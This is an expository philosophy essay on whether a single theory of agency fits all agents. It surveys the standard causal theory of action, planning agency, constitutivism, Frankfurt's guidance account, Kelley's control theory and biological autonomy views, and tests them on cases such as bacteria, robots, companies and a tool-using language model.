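# Whether One Theory of Agency Fits All Agents, Including Artificial Ones

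## What it would mean to have one theory of agency

In philosophy, an agent is something that can act, not merely something that things happen to, and agency is that capacity. Adult human beings are the usual example. But biologists, economists, lawyers and engineers also call animals, cells, companies, robots and computer programs agents, and philosophers disagree about whether all of these share a nature that a single theory could describe. Some have offered such a theory, while others think there can only be a collection of tests, each suited to one kind of case.

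### Doing and happening

When a gust of wind knocks a man to the ground and he gets up again, the fall happens to him, but getting up is something he does. Luca Ferrero uses this example in *An Introduction to the Philosophy of Agency* (2022) and points out that much depends on this distinction. It would be a mistake to dodge a chasing dog as if it were a flying ball, or to ask the dog for a justification, though it makes sense to ask a human pursuer for one.

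Most cases are easy to sort into actions and things that merely happen to a person, but language is a poor guide to the rest. "I spilled the coffee" can be true if the speaker meant to spill it, if he emptied the cup on purpose thinking it held tea, or if somebody jiggled his hand. In *Agency*, the philosopher Donald Davidson (1971) counts the spilling as his action in the first two cases but not the third. Likewise, "I danced" describes an action and "I contracted malaria" does not, though they have the same grammatical form. Davidson took the many clear cases as a reason to hope that one principle lies behind them, but he warned that the question might be misguided.

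An action is what an agent does in exercising its agency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Agency* reserves the word "agency" for the exercise, while Ferrero uses it for the capacity, which an agent keeps when it is not using it. Naming the capacity is more useful, because a person under anaesthetic is still an agent. If someone else lifts her arm, she is still an agent, although she is not the agent of that movement.

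A general theory of agency is an informative account of what makes any agent an agent. It would normally state the constitutive nature of agents, meaning the features a thing must have to be an agent at all. Having three sides, for example, is part of the constitutive nature of a triangle, but being a particular size is not. A local criterion is a test for agency that holds only for one kind of case or one purpose. For example, a court deciding whether a company agreed to a contract may look for the signature of someone with authority to sign. This test works well enough for companies but doesn't apply to bacteria.

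One complication is that "doing" contrasts with several different things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Action* begins with a fire, which is active when it burns a log. Ants building a nest act in a sense in which the fire does not, and a person knitting a sweater does so intentionally, as an exercise of reason. Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what more there is to raising an arm than the arm's going up. Someone could answer that question without knowing what separates the ants from the fire. So two philosophers who seem to hold rival theories of agency may be answering different questions. Harry Frankfurt, in a passage that Butterfill quotes in his lecture notes, held that at least one contrast is the same in spiders as in people, namely the contrast between being active and being passive with respect to the movements of one's body.

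### Why the quick definitions fail

"Agency is the capacity to act" is true but useless as a theory, because it doesn't explain how acting differs from merely moving. Ferrero considers the obvious replacements (the capacity to make things happen, to make a difference, or to cause some kind of change) and finds that they can apply too broadly, covering even the sun, which causes sunburn, and vinegar, which curdles milk.

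In *Agents and their Actions*, Maria Alvarez and John Hyman (1998) define an agent as something or someone that makes things happen, and they accept that acid dissolving a lump of zinc is a genuine agent. They think ordinary speech supports this, since people say that oxygen rusts iron and talk of cleaning agents. Richard Taylor had denied that acid can be an agent because it is never up to the acid whether the zinc dissolves. Alvarez and Hyman reply that this shows only that the acid cannot choose whether to exercise its power, not that it has no power to exercise. Human beings can choose, and can choose for reasons, so on this view intentional agency is one special kind of agency.

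The sun is therefore a counterexample to the broad definition only for those who already think that agency takes more than causing effects. But the broad definition does little to help anyone decide whether a robot is an agent, because it trivially counts the robot, its battery and the rain on the window as agents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that agents are virtually everywhere in this very broad sense, then turns to narrower senses, which are what the serious disagreements are about.

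Adding a purpose gets closer. Ferrero thinks agency requires some kind of purposiveness. An agent moves towards its goal, adjusts when something gets in the way, and stops when it has arrived. But a marble pushed up the side of a bowl does something similar when it rolls back to the bottom and comes to rest. Ferrero notes that one might want to exclude physical systems that simply tend towards an equilibrium. He leaves open whether a description of outward behaviour could exclude them, or whether an agent must represent its goal internally. A theory cannot require effort either, because a sailor who lets the wind carry the boat, while watching and ready to correct the course, is exercising agency with almost no effort.

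Because of such difficulties, Ferrero does not define agency in his introduction to *The Routledge Handbook of Philosophy of Agency*, which he edited. He suggests that a rough definition can serve until the inquiry shows what agency is. The handbook has 42 chapters, including "Minimal agency", "Animal agency", "Agency and games" and "Artificial and machine agency", but none on what agency is. Ferrero quotes with approval the opening of one chapter, *Agency and Responsibility*, where Pamela Hieronymi (2019) calls "agency" a "term of art" whose meaning a reader might discover by studying the volume. She contrasts it with "responsibility", a word people use in everyday conversation, and starts by sorting out what they mean by it.

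If Hieronymi is right, Alvarez and Hyman's appeal to ordinary speech is weaker, since the way people talk about cleaning agents does not settle what a technical term means. Her remark also suggests that some disputes about agency may be verbal, with each side using the term as its own discipline does. But neither she nor Ferrero concludes that agency has no nature. Ferrero sketches four "pictures" of it: the power to create something new, the self-maintenance of a living thing, causation by the agent's psychology (the standard theory of action is the familiar version), and responsiveness to reasons. He thinks it is too early to say whether one of them, or something else, will prove correct. Each picture fits some cases and has trouble with others. Self-maintenance fits simple organisms but may rule out robots, which have no metabolism. Responsiveness to reasons fits a person making up her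 mind, but it is hard to see how it could apply to a microbe.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Three questions about agency can have different answers, though people often treat them as one: whether the word "agent" has one meaning, whether agents share one underlying property, and whether one theory could settle which things are agents.

Whether the word "agent" has one meaning is a separate question from whether all agents share an underlying property. People long used "jade" in a single sense for a hard ornamental stone, but it turned out to cover two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Conversely, "ice" and "steam" differ in meaning, though both are water. So even if economists and biologists mean different things by "agent", firms and bacteria may still have something important in common. The fact that both disciplines use the same word is hardly evidence of this.

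All agents could also share a nature without there being a general theory of it. Ferrero notes that, on the picture of agency as creation, the creative power might be a distinctive but irreducible feature of agents. Someone who believed this would hold that every agent has this power, but that there is nothing informative to add about what it consists in.

Conversely, one theory could cover all agents even if they shared no inner property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an instrumentalist view, which it credits to Daniel Dennett, that it is appropriate to ascribe agency and mental states to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. This rule applies to every case, but the systems that satisfy it might work quite differently inside. An easier way to cover every case without a shared inner property is to write a list: an agent is an organism that keeps itself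 alive, or a thing that acts on beliefs and desires, or a group with a procedure for making decisions. One could probably write a list that sorts every known case acceptably. But it would not explain why its items belong together or how to classify a new case, so it would not be a general theory in the sense defined above.

### Family resemblance

The best-known argument that one word need not stand for one property uses the example of games. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein asked what board games, card games, ball games and the Olympic games have in common, and told readers to look and see whether there is anything rather than insist that there must be. He compared chess with noughts and crosses to question whether all games are amusing. Players don't compete in patience, and a child who throws a ball at a wall and catches it neither wins nor loses. Chess and tennis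 both take skill, but of very different kinds, and ring-a-ring-a-roses is amusing but has few of these other features.

Wittgenstein thought that if we look at games, we find a network of overlapping similarities, like the build, eye colour and gait of the members of a family. A family resemblance concept is one whose instances overlap in various features without all sharing any one of them. He compared it to a thread, which gets its strength from the overlapping of many fibres even though no fibre runs the whole length. He also anticipated the reply that what games have in common is the long list of their features joined by "or". He said this was only playing with words, like claiming that something runs through the whole thread, namely the overlapping of its fibres.

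Wittgenstein thought the word "game" was perfectly usable without a boundary. People can draw one for a special purpose, just as they can define a pace as 75 centimetres, but they could measure things in paces before anyone defined the length. Someone who thinks agency is like games in this respect will expect local criteria of agency, which are boundaries drawn for special purposes, and nothing deeper. This position is called anti-essentialism about agency, the view that no informative account is true of all agents and only agents. Elijah Millgram's pluralism is one version of it.

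Bernard Suits challenged the example of games in *The Grasshopper* (2014, first published in 1978) by offering the definition that Wittgenstein thought unavailable: playing a game is "a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". The definition is surprisingly good, although it is unclear what the obstacle is in ring-a-ring-a-roses. *A critique of Suits's (alleged) counterexample to Wittgenstein's position* (2019) argues that Suits failed to find a feature common to all games, and that in any case Wittgenstein had no objection to definitions, only to the idea that every definition must capture an essence.

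Colin McGinn, in *Family Resemblance*, objects to comparing games to families. Members of a family share genes, however much their noses and gaits differ. Games have no such hidden unity, so he thinks families are a bad illustration of things that share only overlapping similarities. The objection has more force when applied to agency. Nobody expects to find a hidden mechanism common to chess and patience, but bacteria and spiders are natural things, and they might well have some common organisation behind their differences. A survey of agents that found only overlapping similarities would therefore be some evidence against a shared nature, but far from proof, since a survey of a family's noses before genetics would also have missed what its members share.

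### Six test cases

How plausible a theory of agency looks depends a good deal on the examples one starts from. Elisabeth Pacherie observes that philosophers have tended to take human intentional action as their paradigm, and that this makes it hard to give a positive account of more elementary agency. *Why people are atypical agents* recommends instead taking simple goal-directed systems that run on feedback, such as insects, as the prototypes, with people counting as agents "by extension", as countries and corporations do. A fairer test uses cases that do not all favour the same starting point. A general theory need not match everyone's first impression of these cases, but it should give a verdict on each, or a principled reason for having none, and the reason should come from the same account every time.

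A bacterium swims towards food and keeps itself alive, apparently without anything like a belief. A thermostat also corrects departures from a set temperature, and *Concepts of Agency in Biology* (Okasha, 2023) describes one notion of agency on which even a control system this simple qualifies as an agent. But the thermostat's existence does not depend on the warmth of the room, so nothing is at stake for it. A robot vacuum cleaner falls between the two. It finds its way around furniture and returns to its charger when the battery runs low, which looks a little like feeding, but it does not grow or repair its own body.

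A person with a brain implant is clearly an agent, but it is less clear where the agent ends and which movements are hers. If the device steadies her hand as she writes a letter, she is presumably still the one writing it. But if it set off a movement she had not intended, the movement would seem to be something that happened to her, even though the device is inside her head and she may regard it as part of herself.

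A company signs contracts, owns property and can lose a lawsuit, all through people who are already agents. So a theorist has to decide whether the company is another agent or only a convenient way of talking about its members, and whether it makes sense to say it has beliefs and intentions of its own.

The remaining case is a language model that runs with tools. The model is a program that produces text in response to text, and other software uses some of that text to search the web, run code or send emails. The model can offer reasons for what it does when asked, which no bacterium or ordinary vacuum cleaner can do. It has no metabolism, and whether it has anything that counts as belief or desire is disputed. It is also unclear whether the candidate for agency is the model, a single run of it, or the model together with the tools and the software that connects them.

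## General theories drawn from human action

Since the 1950s, most philosophers of action have started with a person doing something on purpose and asked how this differs from a twitch or a fall. An answer that relies on nothing peculiar to humans might apply to other agents too. The best-known answer is the standard theory of action, on which an action is behaviour caused in the right way by the agent's beliefs, desires or intentions.

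### Reasons as causes

Davidson laid the foundations of the theory in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963), where he asked how a reason explains what somebody did. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Larry goes to Gus the barber because he wants a haircut and believes he can get one there. Davidson called such a pairing of a desire and belief a primary reason. It shows what Larry thought counted in favor of going.

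But Larry may have other reasons that he does not act on. Suppose he also likes cream soda and believes that Gus sells it. That desire and belief would make just as much sense of the trip, though in fact he went for the haircut. Davidson argued that the difference must be causal: only the desire for a haircut made Larry go. Philosophers who deny that reasons are causes need another way to tell the two apart. One suggestion is to ask what the agent would have done in different circumstances. If Mary would have eaten the asparagus even if it had tasted bad, but not if it had been unhealthy, then she ate it for her health. Defenders of this suggestion think that facts about what she would have done depend on her action's purpose and not on its causes.

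Davidson uses his account of reasons to define an action as a bodily movement that a primary reason causes and makes sense of under at least one description. Suppose a woman flips a switch, which turns on the light and alerts a burglar she doesn't know is there. Davidson counts flipping the switch, turning on the light and alerting the burglar as three descriptions of the same movement. She didn't alert the burglar intentionally, but alerting him was still her action because the movement was intentional under the description "flipping the switch". Likewise, Davidson counts spilling the coffee as an action of the man who emptied his cup thinking it held tea.

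The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy extends the theory from actions to agents by saying that a being can act intentionally if its beliefs, desires and intentions would cause the right movements in the right way. This definition does not require a living body, and Ferrero points out that such theories can in principle accommodate machines whose psychology is complex enough. Animals are a harder case. Davidson thought that having beliefs and desires requires language, so on his view cats do not act intentionally. Others ascribe beliefs and desires to animals when this best explains their behaviour, but Kim Sterelny has argued that a drive, which need not represent anything, can sometimes explain it equally well.

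### The climber

Davidson was among the first to notice the theory's main difficulty. In his example, a climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that he loosens his hold, and the other man falls. His desire and belief caused the movement they gave him a reason to make, but he did not let go intentionally, and arguably did nothing at all. A reason must therefore cause the matching movement in the right way, and a theory of action should explain what that way is.

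In another of Davidson's examples, a man shoots at his enemy and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the enemy to death. Firing the gun was an action, but it seems wrong to call the killing intentional. A natural repair is to require that events follow the agent's plan, which in this case did not include a stampede.

The climber's case is harder. Alfred Mele suggests that the intention must cause the movement directly, with no attack of nerves in between. Others require the movement to be sensitive to circumstances. Someone letting go on purpose would move his hands differently if the rope were sticky, and he might not bother to let go if he noticed a safety latch fastening the rope to his hips. The unnerved climber's hands would not adjust like this. Frankfurt thought the important thing was whether the agent is guiding the movement while it happens, and that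 it was a mistake to concentrate on what comes before it.

Philosophers have not agreed on a solution, and Davidson doubted that there was one. If the right kind of causation can only be described as the kind that occurs in action, the theory presupposes what it was supposed to explain. The more promising repairs also raise a less obvious problem, because they rely on guidance and adjustment, and an animal without beliefs could presumably guide and adjust its movements. If guidance is what the climber lacks, then perhaps guidance, rather than belief and desire, makes something an action.

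### Planning agents

Michael Bratman thinks that beliefs and desires alone cannot explain even human action. A woman may want clean teeth and believe that she has to see a dentist to get them, and still not go until she forms an intention to. Davidson came to accept that intentions matter, and he identified them with judgements that an action is desirable. Bratman objects that this misses much of what intentions do. Someone who finds holidays in Poughkeepsie and Daytona Beach equally desirable can settle the question by forming an intention to go to Daytona Beach, without judging it better. The intention also lets her coordinate the rest of her plans, such as how long to stay and which hotel to book. To do this, it must lead her to take the necessary means, and it must be fairly stable, since there is no point in booking a room if she expects to change her mind. Bratman gives a similar account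 of long projects, such as writing a book, and of policies, such as exercising once a week.

Bratman also uses policies to answer a different objection to the standard theory. J. David Velleman argued that a person can disown any ordinary desire that moves him, as an unwilling addict does, so explaining his movements as caused by desires leaves the agent out. Velleman looked for a desire that the agent cannot disown, and proposed the desire to act in accordance with reasons. Mele replied that no desire could play the part of the agent, because desires don't deliberate or decide. He thinks the addict does take part in what he does, though defectively. Bratman instead appeals to "self-governing policies" about which desires to treat as reasons. Someone with a policy of giving no weight to her vindictive desires has taken a stand on them. Bratman thinks such policies have the authority to speak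 for her because they hold her conduct together over time.

Bratman offers this as a model of planning agency, not of all agency, so a cat that stalks a bird and has no plans for next week is no counterexample. Similarly, he explains why it is rational to stick to a plan in the face of temptation by appealing to self-governance, which he takes to be an end that human agents typically share. His explanation doesn't require every agent to have this end.

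### Norms for every agent

Constitutivists cannot accept exceptions so easily, because they hold that some norms bind every agent and that following these norms is part of being an agent. Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, explains the view's appeal by comparing morality with chess. The rules of chess bind only people who have a reason to play, whereas the requirements of morality seem to bind people whatever they want. Constitutivists try to account for this by deriving the requirements from features that anything must have to be an agent, and by arguing that being an agent isn't optional in the way playing chess is.

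Constitutivists ground norms in a feature that they take to be essential to agency. If some agents lacked that feature, they could ignore the norm without ceasing to be agents. Constitutivists therefore need a theory that covers at least all agents that can ask what they ought to do. It need not cover bacteria, which cannot ask that question, but it must cover much more than human psychology.

Christine Korsgaard takes the defining feature of action to be self-constitution. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions*, she holds that a movement is fully an action only if it comes from the person as a whole and not just from one of her impulses. This requires a settled procedure for reaching decisions, something like the constitution of a state. Korsgaard argues that a person can have such a constitution only if she identifies with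 principles that are universal in form. From this she derives a version of Kant's requirement to act only on principles that everyone could act on together without defeating their purpose.

Velleman takes the feature to be an aim of understanding oneself. He argues that people want to know what they are doing, so someone who thinks she is about to go to the store has a motive to make that thought true by going. Paul Katsafanas derives norms from a will to power. Walden (2018), in *Nature, agency, and the nature of agency*, summarizes the resulting requirement as structuring one's activities to constantly overcome challenges.

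Each of these features may be missing in some agents. *Agency's Constitutive Normativity* uses disorders of agency to argue that a person's agency can remain intact even when their actions lack the consistency and unity that Korsgaard requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions Korsgaard's analogy between a person and a state. A state that wanted all activity within its borders to be its own would be totalitarian, and most states leave a good deal to the market. It is unclear why a person should always need to be more unified than that.

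Candace Vogler starts from a less demanding feature of action, which is that nearly all actions consist of steps towards an end, as chopping nuts is a step towards making a salad. It is more plausible that actions have this in common, but Vogler accepts that very little of morality follows from it, and that someone can be thoroughly vicious without being irrational. It seems that the more a philosopher builds into the notion of action, the more norms she can derive from it, but the easier it becomes to find an agent who doesn't fit.

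### The shmagency objection

David Enoch objects that constitutivism would fail even if all agents shared some rich feature. He imagines a "shmagent", who is very like an agent but lacks whatever aim is supposed to be essential to agency. When a constitutivist tells her that she cannot count as an agent without constituting herself, she answers, "I am perfectly happy being a shmagent". Someone who pushes chess pieces around with no interest in checkmate has no reason to obey the rules of chess, and quoting the rules to him does not give him one. Enoch thinks the shmagent similarly needs a reason to be an agent, which the standards of agency cannot provide.

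Ferrero replies that a person cannot stop being an agent while she considers whether to be one, because weighing reasons is itself an exercise of agency. She can, by contrast, stop playing chess while she considers whether to play. A shmagent who argues with philosophers is therefore already an agent, and one who only produces the right sounds is no more of a challenge than a parrot. Ferrero accepts that people can leave agency behind, for example by falling asleep or committing suicide. But a person deliberating about suicide is still looking for a good enough reason, as agents do. Enoch also suggested that the shmagent might take part in agency under protest, like a chess player who only goes through the motions. Ferrero answers that pretending to act is a way of acting, whereas someone who pretends to play chess isn't playing it.

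This reply works against anyone who asks for a reason to be an agent, although Ferrero concedes that it disarms such sceptics without proving them wrong. Other defences do not depend on agency being inescapable. *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* argues that the nature of agency could give agents reasons to act even if nobody had a reason to be an agent. *The Shmagency Question* (2015) contends that philosophers on both sides have misunderstood where the authority of agency's norm comes from.

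A more damaging charge, which Walden finds in the work of Evan Tiffany, is that constitutivists switch between two notions of agency. They use a minimal notion to show that agency is inescapable, then a richer, optional one to derive norms. Anyone who asks what to do must be able to weigh reasons, but it doesn't follow that she must seek out challenges or aim to understand herself. If she doesn't have to, she can sensibly ask why she should be that sort of agent. Tiffany insists on using the same sense of "agency" throughout, and he thinks any sense minimal enough to make agency inescapable will be too minimal to produce substantive norms.

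Ferrero's defence does not answer the charge of equivocation. It relies only on the capacity to act in response to reasons and to ask for and give them, and he deliberately leaves aside whether substantive norms follow. A constitutivist could still try to show that the thinner feature requires the richer one, perhaps by arguing that nobody can weigh reasons without being unified in Korsgaard's sense. Walden points out that critics have to make the charge against one argument at a time, so someone might always find a better argument. To rule that out, critics would need something like Millgram's claim that no substantive feature is common to all agents.

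### Guidance and the spider

Frankfurt tried to describe action in a way that covered animals from the start. He compared a spider walking along the ground with a spider whose legs move in the same pattern because a boy is pulling strings tied to them. Only the first spider is active. Because he thought the contrast was the same in people, he concluded that a theory of action cannot rely on faculties that spiders lack. Davidson's theory would fail this test if spiders have no beliefs, desires or intentions.

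Frankfurt himself proposes that an agent acts when it guides its movements, which means roughly that it is ready to compensate if something interferes with them. But compensation alone is not enough. A person's pupils adjust to changes in brightness, but they are guided by a mechanism inside her rather than by her. Frankfurt therefore has to distinguish guidance by an agent from guidance by one of its parts, and he says little about how the two differ.

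A follower of Davidson could deny that the contrast is the same in spiders and people, or could say that spiders do have intentions. Butterfill's lecture notes, *Mind and Reality Lecture 12*, ask whether we are sure they don't, and refer to research on spider cognition. Even if the research supported the claim that spiders have intentions, the problem would probably remain, because the same argument could be made with a simpler animal.

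### Movement that the mover controls

Mikayla Kelley's recent *A Control Theory of Action* combines the breadth of Frankfurt's theory with Davidson's interest in the agent's aims. Kelley defines action as movement that the mover controls, and gives three conditions for control.

The agent must first have an aim, meaning it must represent the movement as something to bring about. The representation need not be conscious or linguistic, but it must belong to the agent and not merely to one of its subsystems.

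Next, success must not be an accident. To show that there is more than one way to meet this condition, Kelley describes two basketball players who both control their shots. One can sink a free throw whether she is tired or fresh, indoors or outdoors. The other can choose to bounce the ball off the backboard or the rim, or to touch neither, but only in very precise conditions.

Finally, the aim must help to explain the success, and the rest of the explanation must lie mostly within the agent or in something the agent is using. A person whose stomach is already digesting her lunch does not control the digestion by forming an aim to digest. Nor does a patient control her kick if a mind-reading doctor discovers that she intends to kick and taps her knee with a hammer. But Kelley thinks she would control the kick if she knew about the doctor and was relying on him to do this.

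On this account, control always takes some particular form, just as a coloured thing always has some particular colour. Kelley uses this idea to accommodate the older theories, each of which describes one kind of control. In Davidson's, a belief and a desire cause the movement; in Bratman's, an intention sustains it; and in Frankfurt's, a mechanism compensates for disturbances. None of them covers all action. Frankfurt's account, for example, leaves out a frog shooting its tongue at a fly, because the frog seems to act without correcting its aim on the way.

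The climber is still a problem. Kelley grants that he has a small degree of control over dropping his partner, because he would have become nervous and dropped him in a range of similar situations. This is hard to accept. She also describes the climber as intending to drop his partner, whereas Davidson's climber had only a desire and a belief and may never have chosen to let go. For unconvinced readers, she suggests requiring "the right sort of facts" about the agent's body or mind, but it is again difficult to say what the right sort is.

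It is also unclear whether "control" means the same thing in a spider, a person and a machine. In an engineer's sense it can, since all three may correct departures from a target state. But a thermostat does this too, and Kelley wants a sense in which the agent succeeds by its own standards. A person's aims include plans and policies, while a spider presumably has neither but may represent where its legs should go. If both are cases of representing something as to be done, then "control" has one meaning, and the spider and the person have different kinds of it, just as red and blue are different colors.

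Kelley is less sure about machines. She thinks it is unclear whether a heating and ventilation system represents anything as to be done, and even if it does, the aim might belong to the person who built it. The robot vacuum cleaner is a harder case. Suppose it stores a map on which the charger is marked as its destination, can reach the charger from several rooms, and would go somewhere else if the destination changed. It then seems to meet all the conditions, except perhaps that the aim must be its own. Kelley leaves the question of what makes an aim an agent's own for further work, so her theory does not yet settle the case of the robot.

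The theory also leaves out organisms that pursue food or safety without representing them. Kelley acknowledges this and presents her account as a theory of "reflexive action", in which the agent meets a standard it has set for itself. She believes all genuine action is reflexive, but leaves the argument for another occasion. If she is right, a bacterium that represents nothing is not an agent, even when it swims towards food.

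### Adding powers or transforming them

People can plan, give reasons for what they do, and usually know what they are doing without observing themselves. Ferrero asks how these powers are related to the simpler agency of other animals. On an additive view, they add to that simpler agency without changing how it basically works. A woman walking to a bakery does much the same as a dog trotting towards its bowl, but she can also plan the trip and give reasons for it. On a transformative view, these powers change the simpler agency itself. The woman can accept or reject her hunger as a reason to walk, and this makes her walking a different kind of activity from the dog's, even when she gives it no thought.

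Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) is a major source of the second view. She describes a man moving his arm up and down who, when asked why, answers that he is operating a pump, pumping water to a house, and poisoning the people who live there. If he had not known that he was pumping water, he would not have been doing so intentionally. Anscombe thinks that his grasp of what he is doing is part of what makes the movement the action it is, not a separate event that accompanies it. *Über das Problem des Handelns* (2013) develops a related criticism of theories that build an action from an inner part and an outer part linked by causation. Such theories treat the agent's own standpoint as a separable factor. If the critics are right, we cannot expect a human action without the intention to be the same as what a spider does.

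The transformative view threatens a single theory of agency because the obvious way to build one is to find a core that people share with simpler agents and add to it. If the view is right, there is no such core, and Frankfurt's argument loses its main premise, that being active is the same thing in spiders and people.

A general theory could still be possible. Red and blue are both colours, even though red is not colour plus some further ingredient, and one can say informative things about how colours vary in hue, brightness and saturation. Kelley's theory has this structure, so it could be true even if there is no common core. But its general terms would have to mean the same thing in every case. A defender of the transformative view may well doubt that "representing something as to be done" means the same for a spider as for a creature that can ask whether it should be done.

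Pacherie objects to taking intentional action as the model for agency. Someone who starts with beliefs, plans and reasons will tend to describe a bacterium as lacking all of them, which does not distinguish it from a stone. Defenders of the standard theory can reply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests, that it covers only intentional agency and is compatible with more basic kinds. This is reasonable, but it gives up the claim to a general theory, since it leaves open what makes both a person and a bacterium agents. In *Agency* (2026), Pacherie asks what minimal conditions simpler forms of behaviour must meet to count as genuine agency.

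## Theories that tie all agency to living things

Theorists of biological autonomy approach Pacherie's question by asking what a single cell does that a stone or a flame does not, rather than by stripping beliefs and plans from a person to see what remains. They answer that the cell's activity keeps the cell itself in existence, and that its goals come from this. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) turned this idea into a definition meant to cover every agent.

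### Three conditions

Barandiaran and colleagues start from a description they hope nobody will dispute: an agent is a system that does something by itself, in an environment, according to some goal or norm. Many earlier definitions leave words like "action" and "goal" unexplained, so a reader must already know what agents are to apply them. To avoid this, they break the description into three conditions and look for a kind of physical organisation that satisfies all three. Their clearest example is a bacterium swimming towards food such as sugar.

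An agent must be an individual, distinct from its surroundings, and must create that distinction itself. An observer can call a table, a pen and a lamp a "workplace", but only their use to somebody makes them a unit. If every agent were an individual only in this sense, each would need an observer to pick it out, that observer would be an agent needing another observer, and so on without end. This argument shows only that some agents must be individuals in their own right, not that all must. But a bacterium clearly is such an individual. Its chemical reactions build its membrane, and the membrane keeps the chemicals close enough together to react. A gas in a bottle is not an individual in this way, because only the bottle keeps it in one place.

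An agent must also be the source of its interaction with the environment, which is surprisingly hard to define. It need not supply the energy, since a gliding bird, like Ferrero's sailor, lets the wind carry it. Nor is it enough to measure whose changes tend to come first. Apart from a split second at the edge, someone who dives off a cliff is in much the same physical situation as someone who falls. But the diver changed the terms on which she and her surroundings affect each other, from standing on rock to falling through air. Barandiaran and colleagues call such a change modulation, and they express it in three equations, which in slightly simplified notation are:

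dS/dt = F(S, E), given conditions Q

dE/dt = G(S, E), given conditions Q

Δp = H(S), during an interval T, where p is part of Q

S is the state of the agent and E is the state of the environment. The first two equations are symmetrical because the change in each state depends on both states. Q is all the conditions that shape this interaction, and p is the subset the agent can alter. The third equation describes the agent altering p for a limited time. The interaction is asymmetrical because the environment typically does nothing equivalent.

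The bacterium swims in straight runs, broken by tumbles that point it in a random new direction. It tumbles less often when the sugar concentration is rising, so on average it drifts towards water with more sugar. It cannot detect its own position, only whether the signal is getting stronger or weaker, but it changes its own exposure to sugar by changing how its flagella rotate. A cell that merely takes in water by osmosis does not meet this condition, and neither does a kitten whose mother moves it closer to warm it up, because the mother does the moving.

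Barandiaran and colleagues admit that the modeller often chooses whether to treat something as a condition that the agent alters or as one more variable in a symmetrical exchange. This is a bigger problem than they suggest, because they wanted a definition that does not depend on an observer.

The third condition is that the agent regulates the interaction according to a norm of its own. The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease come from her own body, and she is an individual, but they are not actions, because there is no norm they could meet or fail to meet. The same is true of a planet's motion, since a planet cannot fail to obey the law of gravitation. A bacterium, however, can fail to find food, and its norms come from what it needs to go on existing. Without a source of energy, its reactions run down and it can no longer repair its membrane. Swimming towards sugar is therefore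 a success for the bacterium and swimming into poison is a failure, even if nobody is there to judge.

Barandiaran and colleagues also describe one organisation that produces all three conditions, which explains why these conditions belong together. An agent is a network of processes, each of which depends on at least one other process in the network and enables at least one other. Any of these processes would tend to run down if cut off from the network. The network also depends on conditions outside it, and it modulates its exchange with the environment in ways that help to maintain some of its own processes. The pattern of dependence determines what belongs to the agent and what is good or bad for it, and the modulation makes the agent the source of what it does.

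### Self-production and autonomy

The definition builds on the work of the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who in the early 1970s described living things as autopoietic, or self-producing. An autopoietic system makes the components that carry out its own processes, including the boundary that encloses them. A cell does this, unlike a car factory, which makes something other than itself. Self-production gives the cell an identity and a set of needs. To be an agent, the cell must also regulate its interactions with its environment, for instance by pumping ions across its membrane when their concentration inside drifts too far.

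Álvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio base a closely related account of biological autonomy on what they call closure of constraints. A constraint, in their sense, channels a process without being used up in it, as an enzyme does when it speeds up a reaction. But enzymes decay, and the cell has to make new ones with the help of other constraints, which it also has to replace. Matter and energy constantly flow through the cell, but the constraints form a closed circle in which each depends on others for its existence. Moreno and Mossio locate agency in the constraints that regulate the cell's exchanges with its environment, such as the flagellum that moves it towards food. A flame also keeps itself going by drawing in fuel and air, but they do not count it as an agent because it has no parts that maintain one another.

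### Goals without a designer

The best reason to accept such a theory is that it explains where an agent's goals come from. A thermostat's target temperature comes from its owner, and a guided missile's target comes from the people who launched it. Kelley left open what makes a goal an agent's own. A theorist of autonomy can say that a goal is the agent's own when the agent's continued existence depends, directly or indirectly, on pursuing it. This explanation does not require a designer to assign the goal, an observer to read it into the behaviour, or the agent to have a mind.

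Needing something is still different from having it as a norm. A bacterium will fall apart without energy, but it doesn't obviously follow that it ought to look for some. A flame will go out without oxygen, and nobody thinks it has made a mistake. Barandiaran and colleagues can answer that the flame does nothing to regulate its oxygen supply, while the bacterium is organised to compensate for shortages. That difference is relevant, but someone who doubts that facts about survival can create standards of success will probably doubt that facts about compensation can.

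### Fulda's two strategies

In *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, Fulda sets two requirements for a scientifically respectable concept of agency. Biologists must be able to say what in the physical world makes something an agent, and the concept must explain something that a description of physical causes leaves out. Fulda thinks the constitutive strategy of Moreno and Mossio and of Barandiaran and colleagues meets only the first requirement, while the dynamical strategy, which the philosopher Denis Walsh developed, meets only the second.

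The dynamical strategy defines agency by a pattern of behaviour. A cheetah chasing a gazelle would turn left if the gazelle jumped left, and right if it jumped right. An amoeba hunting smaller organisms shows much the same pattern, although it has no legs or brain. A molecular account of the bacterium explains how it made this particular run towards the sugar, but it does not show that the bacterium would have responded differently if the sugar had been elsewhere, or might have used another pathway if this one had failed. To capture such facts, Walsh and Fulda describe an organism as having goals, a repertoire of possible responses, and "affordances", which are features of its situation that help or hinder it. They define these three notions in terms of one another and say nothing about what an agent must be like inside.

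Fulda argues that the constitutive strategy confuses causes with reasons, because it treats the fact that an activity causes the system to survive as if it were the fact that the goal requires that activity in the circumstances. Fulda also objects that the strategy ties goals too closely to survival. An animal that tries to catch an insect and misses has failed, but it usually doesn't die. This second objection has less force against Barandiaran and colleagues, who allow norms to come in degrees and require only that an action help to maintain some of the agent's processes.

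Fulda uses both strategies in turn, as physicists do with viscosity. Honey, water and milk are made of different molecules, but they all resist flowing to some degree, and physicists can define viscosity by this behaviour without mentioning molecules. They can then explain how the molecules of a particular fluid produce it. Similarly, Fulda proposes to define agency by the pattern of behaviour that the cheetah and the bacterium show, and to use closure of constraints only to explain how organisms produce that behaviour.

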